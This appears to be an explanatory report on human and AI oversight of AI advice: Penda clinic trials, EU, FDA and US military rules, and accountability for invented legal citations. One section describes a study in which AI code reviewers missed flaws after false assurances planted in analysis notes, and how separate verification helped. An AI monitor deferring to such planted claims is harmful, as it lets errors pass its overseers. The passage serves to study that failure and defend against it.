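The colours put the visits in the right order, but a third of those with a green light for treatment still contained a treatment error. That is far above a threshold of 4%, so Penda could not have used green to decide which visits to leave unchecked. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, and many of the errors were probably minor, so the true threshold may be higher than 4%, but it would have to be much higher for green visits to be safe to ignore.

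### Harmful advice and ignored good advice at Penda

Agweyu and colleagues evaluated the safety of the earlier, push-button version at 16 clinics and found that clinicians took up a larger share of the harmful advice than of the beneficial advice. Ignored good advice was still the more common problem in absolute terms. Clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan despite the tool's helpful guidance against it in 362 consultations, while harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67.

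Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the interrupting version in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and dying. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

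After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other. The trial is therefore weak evidence for a benefit, and weak evidence against one because it was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate.

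Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. Better decisions may have had little effect on the main outcome because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. The trial also began in the same chain of clinics four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

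A panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, which warned of problems the tool had rated as critical. The panel judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians did not follow 232 of the 1,000. Even if those included all 82 alerts that were neutral, unsafe or inappropriate, clinicians did not follow at least 150 sound ones. The panel found no serious adverse event that the tool had caused, though a trial of this size could easily miss a rare one.

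Averages can hide individual cases in which an alert matters a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a clinician named Njeri, who said she would have sent a child home if the tool had not prompted her to look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. In the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not display reliably at that early stage.

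### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI might review the first one's advice better than clinicians, who can ignore good warnings and miss bad advice. It does not tire, and pipelines that check an answer claim by claim already use one model to verify another's text. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the first AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If the second catches 80% of them, 10 get through. If the second would also make 20 of those errors and therefore misses them, it catches 80% of the other 30 and lets 26 through. Models from different companies do share mistakes. For example, five of them independently invented software packages with the same names.

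The 2025 Penda study may show a related problem. Physicians estimated that the tool had reduced treatment errors by 13%, while GPT-4.1, given the same instructions, estimated 22%. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from the same company. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians who write notes for one language model to assess may start to get better scores from another, even if their care has not improved as much.

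A reviewing model may also defer to the system it is supposed to check. *Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 study, tested this on computer code. Eleven model configurations looked for security flaws in functions accompanied by notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models had the code and could have tested either claim against it.

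False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. These misses resemble omission errors in people. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

Telling the models to treat the notes as unverified claims seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared on new data. The researchers got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate step before the audit, then showing it the notes that had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For another, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The experiment covered only short pieces of code, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown.

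The finding matters for selective review because a rating of "safe" is an assurance. If the second AI receives the first AI's rating, or its statement that a test confirms poor kidney function, it may accept the claim without opening the record. A hospital can avoid this by giving the second AI only the patient's record, having it recommend a dose, and sending the case to a doctor if that dose differs from the first AI's.

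The hospital would still need people to audit cases in which both models agree, because the models also agree when they make the same mistake. Those audits would also show how independent the models are. The second AI might catch 80% of the errors that testers plant but few of the first AI's real errors, and the errors found in the audits would be the first sign of this.

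## What the law requires of human oversight and who answers for errors

The main laws on human oversight rarely require a hospital to measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch, though it could do so by planting errors or auditing a sample. Four sets of rules matter most for the doctors, caseworkers and officers who receive AI advice: the EU's AI Act, European data protection law, the US rules on medical software and the US military's policy on weapons. They differ in what the reviewer must be able to do and what anyone has to prove beforehand.

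### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and the AI in many medical devices, but not military systems. Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

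- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt, with a "stop" button or something similar

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Although the law separates the maker's duties from those of the organisation, both can contribute to automation bias, since the maker designs the screen and the hospital decides how many orders a doctor has to review in an hour.

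The duty concerning automation bias is weak because knowing about a bias does little to prevent it. In an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one despite a warning, though they also had a financial reason to do so. The power to override the AI is more useful, since a reviewer without it cannot correct anything. But a doctor with that power may still lack the time to use it, or may have no evidence apart from the AI's summary.

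Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If, for example, each checker rejects 60% of false matches and 5% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16% of false matches, compared with 40% for a single checker. They will also reject nearly 10% of true matches between them. The real gain is probably smaller, because a lookalike who fools one checker may well fool the other. Checking separately is important, because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, missed about as many events as people working alone.

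The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

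Makers will then need technical documentation that assesses their oversight measures. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and Article 14 does not specify the kind of test called for in The Parliament Magazine, in which real users face wrong outputs. The Act therefore requires a capable and empowered person, but not clear proof that the person catches errors. A regulator could still argue that oversight cannot be called effective without testing.

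### When a decision is no longer solely automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, with tighter limits for health data. Because the article covers only fully automated decisions, a bank or benefits office might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve".

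European guidelines rule out that shortcut. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by Spain's data protection authority, quotes them: a person who routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result" does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. AEPD turns this into a series of practical tests:

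| What the reviewer needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
| Authority | A prison officer cannot alter an algorithm's prediction that an inmate will reoffend |
| Training | The person reviewing an automated diagnosis does not work in that specialty |
| Independence | The employer limits the number of overrides, or penalises people who make them |
| A chance to step in | The decision takes effect at once, as when a passenger is about to board a flight |
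| Information | The reviewer cannot see the data behind the output, or relevant facts that the system ignored |
| Time | The reviewer has 100 reports of 100 pages each to check every day, or 21 pages a minute |

These tests closely match the conditions a reviewer needs to catch errors. The main condition they omit is that the reviewer and the AI should tend to make different mistakes.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked for the data behind that information, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

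The court ruled that the score itself was an automated decision if it played a determining role in whether someone got credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

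An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely by placing a person between the score and the applicant. It is less clear how much that person has to do. The court relied on the referring court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not examine how bank staff worked. A high rate of agreement does not prove that review is a formality, because a doctor whose AI assistant is right in 97% of cases should agree with it about that often.

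In a more clear-cut Austrian case from September 2025, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen reports that the Austrian authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection. The authority applied Article 22 both to the supplier's automatic screening and to the credit agency whose score had been decisive.

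Requiring a human to have real influence over a decision is stricter than requiring one to be present, but it does not guarantee accuracy. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected the AI's advice, so their decisions were not solely automated, but the advice still led them to discriminate.

Article 22 may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that a proposed reform of the GDPR would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, appears to have dropped that change in its first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

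### The FDA's exemption for advice a professional can check

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets the law's four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
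3. It supports a health professional, not a patient, with recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

An AI that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, so device rules apply even if a radiologist carefully checks its readings. An assistant that uses the patient's notes and a guideline to suggest a blood thinner could qualify. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what the software is for, how it works and how well it performed in validation. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. An assistant that did this reliably would alert the doctor that the record contains no kidney test.

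Time pressure makes software less likely to qualify for the exemption. The FDA does not expect someone making a critical, urgent decision to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation, and it considers automation bias more likely in such cases. An alarm that calls for treatment within minutes would therefore normally come under device rules. The argument about time is the stronger one, because nobody can open a record, find a test and read a guideline in a few seconds. Experiments have only partly supported the argument about bias.

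The guidance has become more lenient in one respect. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated a single recommendation as more likely to cause automation bias than a list of options. Under the 2026 version, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software otherwise meets the criteria. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives this change some support, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses most often when GPT-4 gave them a list.

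A company can meet the fourth criterion without showing that doctors actually review the basis for the software's advice, or that they reject the advice when its basis is poor. Software could qualify even if its users behaved like the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues, who often gave up a correct answer when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

### Weapons and "appropriate" judgement

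The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out US military policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, so a person does not have to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the 2012 version without resolving its ambiguity. The directive's glossary defines 17 terms but does not define this phrase.

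The directive nevertheless requires more evidence than the other three sets of rules. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that a demonstration has shown that its controls, procedures and training allow appropriate judgement. Testing must take place under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and the military must then monitor for changes that could cause failures. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which gives a person on the loop time to intervene. But the demonstration only has to show that operators can exercise judgement, and the directive sets no standard for how often they must stop a wrong shot.

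Many weapons are also exempt from the senior review. It does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Just Security notes that these roughly correspond to having a human in the loop. The review also does not cover supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, so a system like Patriot would probably be exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Weapons that do not go through the review still need testing and trained operators.

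The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software such as Maven if the software only proposes targets, even though people's approval of those proposals may determine whom the military attacks.

The directive is department policy, so it is also easier to change than a law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

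### When a reviewer takes the place of proof

Under three of the four sets of rules, having a suitable human reviewer can reduce the scrutiny that the system or decision receives.

| Rule | Effect of having a reviewer | Evidence required that oversight works |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | None: the duties apply anyway | An assessment of the oversight measures, with no user test specified |
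| GDPR, Article 22 | The prohibition no longer applies | Real influence on the decision, but not accuracy |
| FDA guidance | The software may escape device regulation | None beyond a basis that the professional can review |
| US weapons directive | No senior review if an operator selects the targets | For weapons that need the review, a demonstration that operators can exercise judgement |

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Officials defer to bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. He argued that the policies also do harm, because an agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it. Green thinks rules against solely automated decisions also encourage agencies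 to add a token reviewer.

He proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then get to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Reviewers' measured catch rates range from about one in seven errors to well over half, and some reviewers would reduce the number of errors, so the claim that people cannot oversee AI effectively is too sweeping. But Green's remedy depends only on the weaker claim that lawmakers cannot assume a high catch rate without measuring it, and the experiments support that claim well.

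Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems is harder to test. He relies largely on the policies and on research into how people use algorithms, and does not compare agencies with and without such rules. The FDA exemption is a clear case of the mechanism, though, because Congress made the professional's ability to check the advice a reason for leaving the software unregulated.

Demanding proof would also delay useful tools. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with an AI system even though they ignored many of its good warnings. But much of what is known about oversight at Penda comes from studies run in its own clinics, so at least a large organisation can collect the evidence while introducing a tool.

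### Blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Uber test car is a partial example. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and prosecutors did not charge the company, but she had also been looking at her phone.

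Elish's argument makes Green's more troubling. A rule that requires a reviewer also guarantees someone to blame. If a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds to review each order, it makes proper review impossible but still gets a signature it can point to after a patient has a stroke.

Defenders of human decision-makers can reply that they serve purposes besides accuracy. A patient can ask the doctor for her reasons, a claimant can appeal against a caseworker's ruling, and a court can question the doctor or the caseworker. The GDPR reflects this idea by letting people obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome when an organisation makes an automated decision about them under the exceptions for contracts or consent.

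A person who hears appeals may well catch more errors than one who has to approve every case, because people who appeal usually say what is wrong and may bring evidence the system never had. The woman with atrial fibrillation could tell the doctor that nobody has tested her kidneys. But people appeal only if they know that something may be wrong, and a patient rarely has reason to suspect a slightly low dose.

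Knowing who made a decision is also of limited use without access to the reasons. OQ knew which lender had turned her down, but the lender generally would not have had the details behind the score, and SCHUFA would not disclose them. The court's ruling helped by making SCHUFA answerable for the score it calculated. EU product liability rules adopted in 2024 similarly count software as a product, so an injured patient may have a claim against the software's maker.

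### Lawyers and invented citations

Court filings are a good test of these arguments, because a lawyer who signs one already answers for its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

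Accountability worked in that case. The other side could not find the cited decisions, the judge knew whom to question, and the invented cases did not decide the outcome. In litigation, the opposing lawyer acts as an extra reviewer with independent evidence and a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and few patients have anyone in that role.

The threat of sanctions has not stopped the problem. More than half of the 2,203 cases in the public tracker that *Commit or Abstain?* cites date from 2026, though some of the filings came from people without a lawyer. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and public embarrassment had evidently not been enough to deter others.

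Green's claim that people are unable to provide oversight does not explain these failures, because the lawyers could have checked their citations and didn't. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two and settles whether the case exists. The failures better support his broader point that a duty to check, even one with penalties, is poor evidence that people are checking.

Elish's argument also fits most of these cases badly, because a lawyer with a legal database and days to prepare a filing has plenty of control over what goes into it. The argument is more persuasive when a lawyer relies on a specialist tool whose maker has advertised hallucination-free citations, or when a firm leaves junior staff no time to read the cases. Sanctioning only the person who signed the filing would not address the maker's advertising or the firm's workload.

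In *Ayinde* (2025), which also concerned false citations, the High Court in London found that guidance to lawyers was not enough on its own and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to adopt practical measures. A firm could, for example, have software look up every citation in a case database before anyone signs a filing. That would catch most invented cases without depending on each lawyer's diligence, though someone would still have to read the real cases to see whether they support the argument.
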